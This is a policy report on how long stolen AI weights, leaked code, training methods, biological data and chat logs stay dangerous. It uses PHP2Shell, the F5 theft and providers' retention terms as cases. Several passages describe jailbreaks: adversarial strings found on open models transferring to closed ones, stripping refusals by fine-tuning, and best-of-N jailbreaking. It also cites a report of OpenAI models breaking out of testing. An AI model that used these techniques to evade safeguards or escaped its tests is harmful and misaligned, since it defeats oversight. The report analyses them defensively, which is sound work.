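GPT-5 kept its lead over open-weight models for a little over eight months, about twice the average lag that Epoch AI reports for 2026. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular model will stay ahead. The scores are also imprecise enough, with a range of 146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5, that open-weight models may have caught up months earlier or later. They also reflect the models as Epoch AI tested them at the time, whereas a thief could have kept improving a stolen copy.

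### A worked example with the current lag

Suppose a developer releases a closed model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 on 3 December 2026, and a thief copies the weights the same day. The thief's lead over other attackers depends on what the thief wants to do with the model.

| Use of the stolen model | Lag assumed | When the lead would end |
|---|---|---|
| General work | 3 months | Early March 2027 |
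| Cyberattacks | 6–7 months | June or early July 2027 |
| Tasks unlike those in public tests | 8–10 months | August to early October 2027 |
| Extracting memorised private data | None applies | When the data stops mattering |
| Finding weaknesses in successor models | None applies | When the developer abandons the design |

The first three dates are rough estimates. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 64 days to match a closed model, but Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. If the next strong open-weight model also took 175 days, even the lead in general work would last until late May.

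No other developer's model can replace the stolen one for the last two uses. A better open-weight model doesn't contain the same private records, so its release doesn't change the risk to the people those records describe. That risk may even grow as extraction methods improve. If the training data included medical conversations, the developer should expect the weights to stay sensitive for as long as the patients live.

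Old weights can also help someone attack a newer model from the same developer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to search for strings of text that made the models obey forbidden requests. The same strings worked against the closed model GPT-3.5 more than 80% of the time, but against Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable because one of their open-weight models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. A direct successor may share much more with the stolen model. GLM-5.3, for example, has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Any estimate of how well such attacks carry over from one generation of a closed model to the next is a projection, and an attack would also have to get past safeguards outside the model, such as filters on its answers.

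### The files a laboratory holds

A laboratory usually holds many versions of each model, and the comparison gives different results for them.

A closed model's lead begins to shrink on the day it is released. GPT-5 has probably lost its lead in general ability, but its developer has to check separately whether it still leads in dangerous skills. Even a model that has fallen behind in everything can be worth protecting because of the data it has memorised and its similarity to newer models. A developer that has promised to preserve retired models has to protect them for as long as it keeps them.

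An unreleased model is usually the most valuable file. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) mentions that in July OpenAI was testing a model more capable than any it had released. If a thief copies such a model three months before its release, and open-weight models match it six months after, the thief's lead lasts nine months. Defenders can usually use a newly released closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards, but a thief with an unreleased model could start looking for flaws before most defenders have access to it.

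Intermediate checkpoints are copies of a model that a laboratory saves during training. They are usually weaker than the finished model, and one from the first weeks may already be worse than the open-weight models anyone can download. But a checkpoint from the end of the base stage contains most of the finished model's knowledge, and a capable thief could complete the training. The laboratory should therefore fine-tune a checkpoint by a realistic amount before comparing it with open-weight models. A checkpoint may also date from before the developer applied unlearning, so it may still contain knowledge the developer later tried to remove.

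Laboratories also make versions that refuse fewer dangerous requests, to measure what a model can do. OpenAI had reduced the refusals of both models in its July test. A version like this saves a thief some work, but fine-tuning can remove refusals so easily that the ordinary version needs nearly the same protection. The difference is much larger if the developer left dangerous material out of one version's training data, because the other version then contains knowledge that the first lacks.

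A small model that a company has fine-tuned on customer records may have memorised them, even if it performs worse than a freely downloadable model at everything. Comparing the two models' abilities would miss this risk. The company should give the model the same protection as the records unless an extraction test gives good reason not to.

### Whether the risk lasts beyond the first months

The argument that theft matters mainly in the first months depends on open-weight models catching up quickly. Once they do, a thief has no advantage over anybody else, and guarding the old file prevents little harm. Newer models are also cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. Few attackers would rent a large server to run an old model if a newer one on their own computer worked as well.

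Nevo disagrees. He tells Rodriguez and Harris that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it still can after its developer releases a better one. That is true, but the stolen model should be compared with open-weight models, not its developer's next model. If an open-weight model can give the same help, keeping the stolen one secret would not have prevented the harm. Nevo's argument applies best to abilities that no open-weight model has, because open-weight developers either haven't managed to match them or have deliberately left them out.

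A short lead can also cause lasting harm. A thief could use a stolen model to break into hundreds of companies in the first month, and the harm to them would remain after an equally capable open-weight model appeared in the sixth. This supports spending the most on protecting a model's weights before and just after its release.

Nevo also suggests that a theft could put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is today, because even a country with no AI developers of its own can now download a model about three months behind the best. A country with strong developers could still benefit after the stolen model became obsolete, if it had used that model to train its own next one by distillation.

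Developers could settle much of this disagreement by testing their own retired models. They could remove a year-old model's safeguards, give it current tools and fine-tuning, and compare it with the best open-weight model on private tests of dangerous tasks. If the old model did worse on nearly all the tests, the result would support the view that theft matters mainly in the first months. If it did better on some, the developer would know which abilities justify longer protection. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the weights.

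A developer could use the same retired models to measure how long the other dangers last. It could try each new extraction method on them and count the planted records recovered. It could also develop attacks on an old model and test how often they work on the current one. If the attacks rarely worked on models one or two generations newer, the developer would have less reason to protect old weights that contain no private data.

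## Assessing leaked source code and scientific research

A stolen model matters less once anyone can download a better one. A thief searches for flaws in stolen source code, the text that programmers write to make a program. Each flaw stops being useful once everyone who runs the software has installed a fix. A scientific finding is harder to deal with because it can't be fixed this way.

### Why stolen code gains value

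Companies usually sell software in compiled form, which computers can run but people find hard to read. The source code shows how the program works, often with programmers' comments on its weak spots. Even so, finding a serious flaw used to take a specialist weeks or months, so a thief with millions of lines of code could examine only a small part. As AI models take over the search, a thief can find more flaws in the same stolen code for less money.

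The danger from a single flaw lasts for

U − A

where A is the date when an attacker can first find and exploit the flaw, and U is the date when the last system worth attacking receives the repair. If U comes first, the flaw does no harm. Better models bring A forward, but the owner of the software can use them too, and so bring U forward.

Old code contains many flaws for both attackers and defenders to find. In January 2026, the developers of OpenSSL, which handles encryption for much of the internet, fixed 12 flaws, all found by an AI system from the start-up AISLE. Some were more than 25 years old. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems. By July, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos had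 found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software it tried.

Models have also improved at exploiting flaws, which is a separate skill from finding them. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, but in several hundred attempts it built a working attack from them only twice. Mythos Preview, a newer model, built 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The attacks ran in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's defences, and Mozilla had already repaired the flaws. Still, a thief who had stored a list of those flaws could have done far more with it a few months later.

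### The PHP case

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of an estimated 70% of websites. Its source code is public, so attackers and defenders can both search it for flaws. In 2024, the security firm Quarkslab spent two months on PHP's first outside audit in years. The budget was tight, so Quarkslab audited only the most critical parts, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that the audit found 27 vulnerabilities.

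While fixing one of them, a developer noticed another problem in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. The security team suspected that somebody could exploit it but found no way to do so. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's add-ons. The team tried to choose one by consensus, and work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the delay as a structural failure.

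Calif, another security firm, began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme. On 11 August, one of its researchers supplied the missing step by reporting an attack that let an outsider run code on a PHP server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. Since three teams reported the problem within two weeks of each other, others could probably find it too.

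The repair took much longer than the discovery. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and contractors (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). The PHP Foundation notes that since 1 July the team had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The developers finished the repair on 18 October. It changed 390 files (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*).

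The team planned to release the repair on Thursday 22 October, together with one for a related flaw. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that somebody was already trying to exploit them on 17 October. Rumours then spread on social media, and Calif posted a video of its attack by mistake. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the video sped up other people's attempts to build an attack, even after Calif deleted it. On Wednesday morning, the software company Chainguard published files containing the repair before PHP did, so attackers could study what had changed while most users were still waiting for the release.

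PHP released the fixes that afternoon, a day early and 71 days after Calif's report. Poor advice had also spread with the rumours. Daubois points out that the most common recommendation, switching off a particular setting, protected only against the second flaw.

### Feared and observed attacks

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, including at least 758,000 on versions that no longer receive fixes. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix.

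Many attackers tried to use PHP2Shell, but few are known to have succeeded. The security company CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counts 1,187 addresses that sent attack requests in the first five days. By 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests, and a researcher at Perplexity had watched attackers take control of decoy servers 35 times. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* notes that the researcher had deliberately made the decoys easy to attack. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that Palo Alto Networks withdrew an early claim that hackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency.

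Two days later, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described a better-documented case. An intruder, possibly linked to China, took full control of 25 servers in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The intruder started with about 19,000 exposed firewalls, narrowed them to 240 targets and succeeded against roughly one in ten. The style of nearly 40 scripts and the AI tools on the attacker's own machines suggested that the attacker had used AI models to help write the attack.

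Firewalls were a good target because many contain PHP but depend on their manufacturer to patch it. A day after PHP released its patch, Palo Alto Networks still had none for any version of its firewall software (Zorz, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers*). By 30 October, attackers had broken into some of the company's firewalls but no sites running WordPress, the most popular website software built on PHP (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*).

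Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The first known attack attempts came more than two months after Calif's report, which supports this view. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry then overreacted. This is harder to settle, because the rush to repair servers may be why so few attacks succeeded. A reliable attack may already exist. SC Media UK quotes the head of the security company Trail of Bits as saying that its unpublished attack works on standard servers under normal conditions. If so, unrepaired servers have been safe mainly because few people have a good attack, and that could change quickly.

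It is also hard to know when a flaw has been fixed everywhere. In late November, researchers disclosed another flaw that reopened the same route into PHP (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

### The theft from F5

Unlike PHP's code, which was public, the code stolen from the American company F5 was private. F5's BIG-IP devices manage and protect network traffic for many large organisations. On 15 October 2025, F5 announced that hackers working for a government had been inside its systems for a long time and had taken part of the BIG-IP source code, along with internal information about flaws that F5 had not yet repaired. F5 had discovered the intrusion on 9 August, and released repairs for 44 flaws on the day of the announcement. It knew of no critical flaws among the unrepaired ones and no attacks that used them.

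The stolen flaw reports were most dangerous before that release, because the thief didn't have to search for the flaws. Afterwards, they were useful only against customers who hadn't installed the repairs. The source code remains useful because it still contains whatever flaws nobody had found by October 2025, and each new generation of models gives the thief another chance to find them.

Severity ratings can also become outdated. F5 first described one of the flaws it fixed that October as a way to crash a device. In March 2026, it raised the rating because attackers could also use the flaw to run their own code and were already doing so on unpatched devices. No public evidence connects these attacks to the theft. But an assessor who had dismissed the stolen report as minor would have been wrong within six months, much as PHP's team was wrong about a problem with no known attack.

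The owner does have one advantage, which is that a thief may hesitate to paste stolen code into a commercial AI service that watches for misuse. The thief can run an open-weight model privately instead, but AISI estimates that these models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattack skills. An owner who searches the stolen version as soon as a stronger closed model comes out has about that long to find flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes. If a repair takes 71 days, as PHP's did, customers have between seven weeks and four and a half months left to install it. The owner loses this head start if the thief can use a closed model undetected.

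The owner should search for flaws in the version the thief took, because customers may still be running it. The search can stop once nobody uses that version or any later code that inherited its flaws. The owner should deal with passwords and keys in the code much sooner, since a thief can use them without searching for flaws.

### How a finding becomes an information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Detailed data can be hazardous, but so can the mere idea that something is possible. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which somebody points out which of many available facts is the dangerous one. The PHP rumours did this even though the code had been public for years and most of their technical details were wrong, because attackers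 learned from them that a search would be worthwhile.

A finding that is only one step towards harm can stay safe for as long as the remaining steps are hard. A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose an attacker needs both the finding and some further work, and the two are independent:

chance of success = a × b

Here a is the chance that the attacker obtains the finding, and b is the chance of completing everything else. Publication raises a from 10%, the chance that the attacker rediscovers the finding, to 100%.

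| Situation | Success if unpublished | Success if published | Increase from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, b = 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| Later, b = 50% | 5% | 50% | 45 points |
| Later, and AI raises a to 80% without publication | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The numbers are invented, but the first two rows show how the harm from an unchanged document can grow fifty-fold when the remaining work gets easier. The last row illustrates a common objection to secrecy, which is that withholding a finding achieves less if models can soon rediscover it, even though the overall danger is high. A reviewer therefore needs to estimate how fast AI is improving at both rediscovering the finding and doing the remaining work, because forecasting b alone will overstate the benefit of secrecy.

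### Leaked AI training methods

An AI company's training methods are easy to steal, because a method may take only a few pages to describe and an employee can remember it. A method's usefulness to a thief depends mostly on how much computing power the thief has. If a method makes training three times as efficient, it gives someone with 100 chips the equivalent of 200 more, and someone with 100,000 chips the equivalent of 200,000 more.

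Some methods favour large developers even more than this. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this in 2025 and found that improvements measured at small scale explained less than a hundredfold gain. They traced most of the rest to changes that help more as computing grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A small group that steals such a method may see little benefit.

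In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The files could save years of work for a company with the money to build its own data centres, but they would be almost useless to a criminal gang.

Competitors may also discover a secret method independently. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method that achieved similar results. Researchers at Berkeley soon used the same approach to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle for about $30, though matching o1 took far more computing. A leak of o1's method in October 2024 would have given a well-equipped competitor a few months' advantage and most other people very little.

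The number of people who can afford to use a leaked method grows only slowly as chips get cheaper. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the cost of computing takes nearly nine years to fall tenfold. But some methods, such as those for removing a model's refusals, need little computing, so anyone with the weights can use them as soon as the methods leak.

### Biological data and tiered access

Most biological data is harmless and useful to medicine. The concern is a small part of it, mainly data that would help a model predict what makes a pathogen more dangerous. A model can learn general patterns from thousands of such measurements, even if a person might learn little from them. In a March 2025 report, the US National Academies concluded that AI tools at that time could not design a new virus, partly because suitable training data did not exist. They recommended tracking new datasets and the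 abilities each might make possible.

A February 2026 proposal in *Science*, from a group including Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield, would act on that kind of assessment by sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Nearly all data would stay open, while higher levels would add conditions such as identity checks and working inside a secure environment. The group focuses on new data because data that is already public can't be recalled.

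In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues published a weakness in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous material, after spending months helping the manufacturers improve that software. The article leaves out the most sensitive details, which a non-profit, IBBIS, keeps in tiers. IBBIS checks who is asking and why before it releases anything, and the agreement allows it to relax the restrictions later. The arrangement resembles PHP's planned disclosure, except that some information stays restricted after the software is repaired.

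Developers can also leave hazardous data out of a model's training, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on them. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability with public data. Filtering therefore works for longer when the data is also hard to obtain, which is the main technical argument for controlling access to the data.

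### Openness against restriction

The PHP case is good evidence that openness helps defenders. Because anyone could read the code, several independent teams checked it and found a dangerous flaw that PHP's own developers had been unable to assess. F5's customers depended much more on F5 and the specialists it hired. Open code is still compatible with temporary secrecy about its flaws. PHP's defenders relied on such secrecy while they worked on the repair, and the leak helped attackers.

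Scientists also need openness to replicate each other's work. In 2021, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology reported on its attempt to repeat 193 experiments from influential papers. No paper described an experiment fully enough for the team to plan a repeat without asking the original researchers. The team eventually repeated 50 of the experiments. Withholding more data would make errors harder to catch.

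Medicine provides the most persuasive case for publishing research quickly. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Waiting even a few more weeks for approval could have led to many more deaths, so any tiered system needs a fast route for emergencies.

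The evidence for restricting biological data is less direct, because nobody can ethically test the harm. In a 2025 test of practical virology knowledge, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. This suggests that models can supply some of the know-how whose scarcity used to make published findings harder to misuse. A trial that summer, in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, found much less effect. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

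The trial is better evidence of what novices could do in 2025, because answering questions isn't the same as working at a bench. It can't show how much today's models would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist. Few people in either group completed the tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Together, the two results support restricting a narrow set of new, unusually informative data, but they don't justify closing ordinary biological databases, where the benefits of openness are much better documented.

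### Questions before release

A reviewer can put the same questions to a flaw report, a training method or a dataset.

1. What step is missing for misuse? List what somebody would still need after reading the material, including skill, equipment, money and further data. Ask a specialist from outside the project to look for shortcuts. If the only protection is that nobody has found a way yet, as with PHP in 2024, treat the step as likely to fall.

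2. Who could supply it? The answer may be a handful of companies with large data centres, any trained specialist, or a model that anyone can download. Check also how many groups are working on the same problem. If several are close to the finding, secrecy will protect it only briefly, and that time is best spent on a defence.

3. How quickly is it getting easier? Where it is safe to do so, give a harmless version of the missing step to a current model and to one from a year earlier. A jump like the one from 2 Firefox attacks to 181 is a strong warning. For laboratory work, written tests can exaggerate progress, so trials with real people are more informative. Set a date to repeat the test, because a decision to withhold may also become unnecessary.

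4. Can the release be staged? Those who can repair the problem should come first, followed by vetted researchers and then everyone else. Anthropic told the designers of the HAWK signature scheme about its attack in June 2026, a month before publishing. A longer list of early recipients makes a leak more likely, so the repair should be ready to go out ahead of schedule. Where no repair is possible, the reviewer can begin with the conclusions and hold back the underlying data, which the researchers can still publish later if the risk turns out to be small.

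## Deciding what to keep and for how long

A holder who has worked out what an asset could later be used for still has to decide whether to keep it. Keeping it for a given period is worthwhile if

benefit > chance of copying × chance of a capability × chance it still matters × harm

The right-hand side is the expected harm, which is the chances of the three conditions for retrospective risk multiplied by the harm that follows if all three hold. If any one of the chances is close to zero, keeping the asset carries little expected harm.

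### Estimating the inputs

The chance of copying should cover every way a copy can get out, including theft, a careless supplier and a departing employee. One rough method is to count known cases at similar organisations. If 50 of them suffered five such losses between them over five years, that is five losses in 250 years of operation, or 2% a year. The true figure is probably higher, because organisations don't notice every theft. With a yearly chance c and a retention period of t years, the chance of at least one copy is

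1 − (1 − c)^t

The estimated chance that AI will become able to exploit the material covers the whole time a thief might keep a copy, which can be much longer than the retention period. If a skilled person can already exploit the material by hand, 90% is a reasonable estimate. If exploiting it would take a scientific advance whose timing nobody can predict, the holder can try both 10% and 50% and see whether the decision changes.

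Stored content is dangerous only if it still matters when someone gains the capability to exploit it, so the holder should estimate the chance that the capability will have arrived by a given date together with the chance that the content will still matter then. Payment card numbers that expire within five years are worthless to someone who can only decrypt them in ten, but a genome or a medical history will almost certainly still matter for decades. Mosca's rule makes the same comparison using fixed dates instead of chances.

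Harm includes losses to the people the data describes, who usually lose more than the holder. The UK regulator's fine on 23andMe came to about £15 for each UK resident affected, which is a poor measure of the harm a person could suffer over a lifetime from having their genome exposed.

The benefit of keeping an asset longer is what the holder would lose by deleting it earlier. Many holders can measure part of this benefit by checking how often in the past year staff opened records more than 30 days old, and what resulted. Possible future uses count too, but the holder should multiply the value of each by its probability, just as with possible harms.

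### Thirty days or five years

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a company stores one month of one person's conversations with a chatbot, and the chance that someone steals a copy is 2% a year. The total chance of theft is about 0.17% if the company deletes the record after 30 days and 9.6% if it keeps it for five years, about 58 times as high.

Suppose also that the chance of a capability is 50%, the chance that the content still matters is 40%, and the harm is $1,000. A stolen record then causes $200 of harm on average. Multiplying by the chance of theft gives an expected harm of $0.33 for 30 days and $19.22 for five years. If the record brings $2 of benefit in its first 30 days, mostly by helping to catch misuse, and another $5 over the rest of the five years, the company should delete it after 30 days, because keeping it for five years would add $18.88 of expected harm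 for $5 of benefit.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected harm added by keeping for five years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18.88 | 30 days |
| Yearly chance of theft is 0.5% | $4.87 | Five years, narrowly |
| Capability is certain | $37.77 | 30 days |
| Chance of a capability is 10% | $3.78 | Five years |
| Chance that the content still matters is 10% | $4.72 | Five years, narrowly |
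| Harm is $100 | $1.89 | Five years |
| Harm is $10,000 | $188.84 | 30 days |
| Extra benefit is $25 instead of $5 | $18.88 | Five years |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, cutting any of them to a quarter has about the same effect, which here is just enough to reverse the decision. The most important inputs to get right are therefore those that could plausibly be wrong by that much. A chance of 50% can at most double, however fast AI improves, but the harm can vary far more between records. A description of a violent partner may be thousands of times more damaging than a request for a recipe. A company will therefore usually gain more from sorting its records by sensitivity than from refining its forecasts of AI. Even 30 days may be too long to keep the most sensitive records. For a record that could cause $10,000 of harm, the expected harm over 30 days is $3.32, which exceeds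 the $2 benefit.

The best period may lie between the two. In the original example, expected harm builds up at about 33 cents a month. If $3 of the extra $5 came in months two through six, the record would earn 60 cents a month during that time, and the company should keep it for six months.

The calculation treats each record separately, but a thief usually takes everything at once. Over five years of operation, the company has a 9.6% chance of at least one theft under either policy. The thief would get one month of everybody's conversations under 30-day retention, but up to 60 months under five-year retention, and could then follow the same person through that whole period.

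The chance of theft may also rise as AI improves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models in recent months, including sophisticated cyberattacks and the use of stolen customer credentials. Defenders have the same models, so the overall effect is uncertain. If the yearly chance started at 2% and rose by half each year, the chance of a theft within five years would be about 24%, compared with 9.6% if it stayed at 2%. A company that deletes its records monthly could change its policy for the next month's records as the risk rose, but a company with a five-year archive would already have most of those records at risk.

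### What the records are good for

The best argument for keeping logs for a short time is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't connect them. Nor could it have connected the requests in the distillation campaign that averaged only 26 exchanges per account per day.

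Anthropic used this argument to require 30 days of retention for its most capable models from 9 June 2026. The rule also applied to business customers who had zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. They had to accept storage or use older models. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose AI tests depend on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5.

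OpenAI believes a provider can detect such patterns without holding readable logs. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that keeps conversations on the customer's own infrastructure. Software looks for patterns across them and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any risk it finds. Anthropic has developed a similar system with more than 100 customers. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers can now keep their prompts and answers on their own servers.

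In both systems, each customer stores its own conversations. A thief can no longer take many customers' logs from one provider, but some customers will protect their logs less well than the provider would. A customer using such a system should therefore apply the decision rule to its own copy.

Investigating a break-in can require much older records. F5 and 23andMe both discovered their intrusions so late that a 30-day log would no longer have covered the start. But investigators mostly need to know who opened which files and when, and a list of those events reveals much less than the files do. An organisation can keep the list for a year or more and delete the content sooner.

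Companies also use old conversations to train and study their models. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic justifies its five-year retention period by saying it expects this to improve its models and its detection of harmful use. But some research needs far less than the whole archive. A random sample of 10,000 conversations is enough to estimate what share of users ask for medical advice to within about one percentage point, even if the archive holds ten million. Studying rare behaviour requires a larger sample, because 10,000 conversations may contain only one or two cases.

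Users have their own reasons for keeping conversations, such as returning to an unfinished project. This is a good reason to let them save what they choose, but a weaker reason to keep everything until they delete it, since many people never delete old conversations.

### What the main providers keep

The table lists the retention periods in the providers' terms. The last column applies the same illustrative 2% to every provider, so its differences reflect only how long data is kept, not how secure each company is.

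| Data | Stated period | Chance that someone copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini: temporary chats, or chats with activity saving off | 72 hours | 0.02% |
| ChatGPT: temporary chats | Up to 30 days | 0.17% |
| OpenAI API: logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days by default | 0.17% |
| Anthropic API: prompts and answers | Up to 30 days by default | 0.17% |
| Gemini: saved chats | 18 months by default | 3.0% |
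| Claude: chats flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years | 4.0% |
| Gemini: chats that human reviewers have read | Up to 3 years | 5.9% |
| Claude: chats that users allow for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | 9.6% |
| ChatGPT and Claude: saved chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | No fixed limit |

Anthropic's two best-known retention periods, 30 days and five years, start at different times. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the 30 days begin when a user deletes a chat, so they don't limit how long an undeleted chat can be kept. The five years apply to chats that users start or resume after allowing Anthropic to train on their data. Withdrawing that permission or deleting a chat keeps the material out of future training but doesn't remove it from models that Anthropic has already trained.

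Exceptions to the standard retention periods often matter more than the periods themselves. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years, scores from its safety software for up to seven, and feedback for five. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same exceptions for business customers. Flagged chats are probably more embarrassing or incriminating than average, so the chats kept longer are the ones that would do more harm if leaked.

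Deleting a chat doesn't always remove everything connected with it. In ChatGPT, a file that the user has saved separately remains after they delete the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google disconnects chats seen by human reviewers from the user's account and keeps them even if the user deletes their activity. Gemini automatically deletes other activity after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

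Providers also change their terms. An older version of Anthropic's help page allowed the company to keep prompts and answers for 90 days and feedback for ten years. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after giving written notice. A business that relies on a provider's terms should keep a dated copy and check the current terms whenever it adopts a new model.

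### Promises to keep old models

A company may promise never to delete its model weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving model weights for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment covers every model it has released and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* restates the commitment and adds that the company hopes to make past models available again at some point. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

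Anthropic's reasons for promising to preserve its models' weights include users who value a particular model, researchers who need old models for comparison, and the possible welfare of the models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, approves of the promise but points out that it lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests arranging for somebody else to keep the weights after that until they are safe to release.

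If the chance of theft is 2% a year, the chance of a theft within 20 years is about 33%. By then the main concern is private data that the model memorised, since open-weight models will have overtaken its general ability. If a new extraction method recovered medical conversations from a retired model, the decision rule might favour deletion, but Anthropic could not delete the weights without breaking its promise to keep them. A developer considering a similar commitment should therefore test for memorised data first, or state in advance what would justify an exception. The promise doesn't require the weights to stay online, so storing them offline can still reduce the chance of theft.

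### Laws that require deletion, storage or limits on sharing

The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so the organisation has to choose one and justify it. The GDPR also allows longer storage for public archives, research and statistics, with safeguards. The EDPB notes that making an anonymous copy doesn't satisfy the principle if the organisation also keeps the original.

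The EU AI Act requires records to be kept for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. Article 12, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires suppliers and users of high-risk systems to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

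These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

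The GDPR and the AI Act conflict less than they seem to, because Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging events but usually not their full content. A recruiter could record that the software rejected application 4,127 at 10:32 and that a manager overruled it, without copying the applicant's CV into the log. The recruiter can then keep the log for six months or longer and delete the CV on a separate, possibly shorter, schedule.

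The European Union's amendment also lets its AI Office order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to check whether it is complying with the Act. With some exceptions, this power covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include the main chatbots. Such an order would override the company's deletion schedule, as would a legal hold (a duty, often imposed by a court, to keep data that the holder would otherwise delete).

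The US has no general federal limit on how long companies may keep personal data, but it does limit who can receive it. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits some transactions and puts conditions on others that would give certain countries, or people connected with them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. The rule has been in force since 8 April 2025. It covers sales by data brokers and contracts with suppliers, employees and investors, according to UNC Greensboro's *Department of Justice Bulk Sensitive Data Regulations and Data Security Program*.

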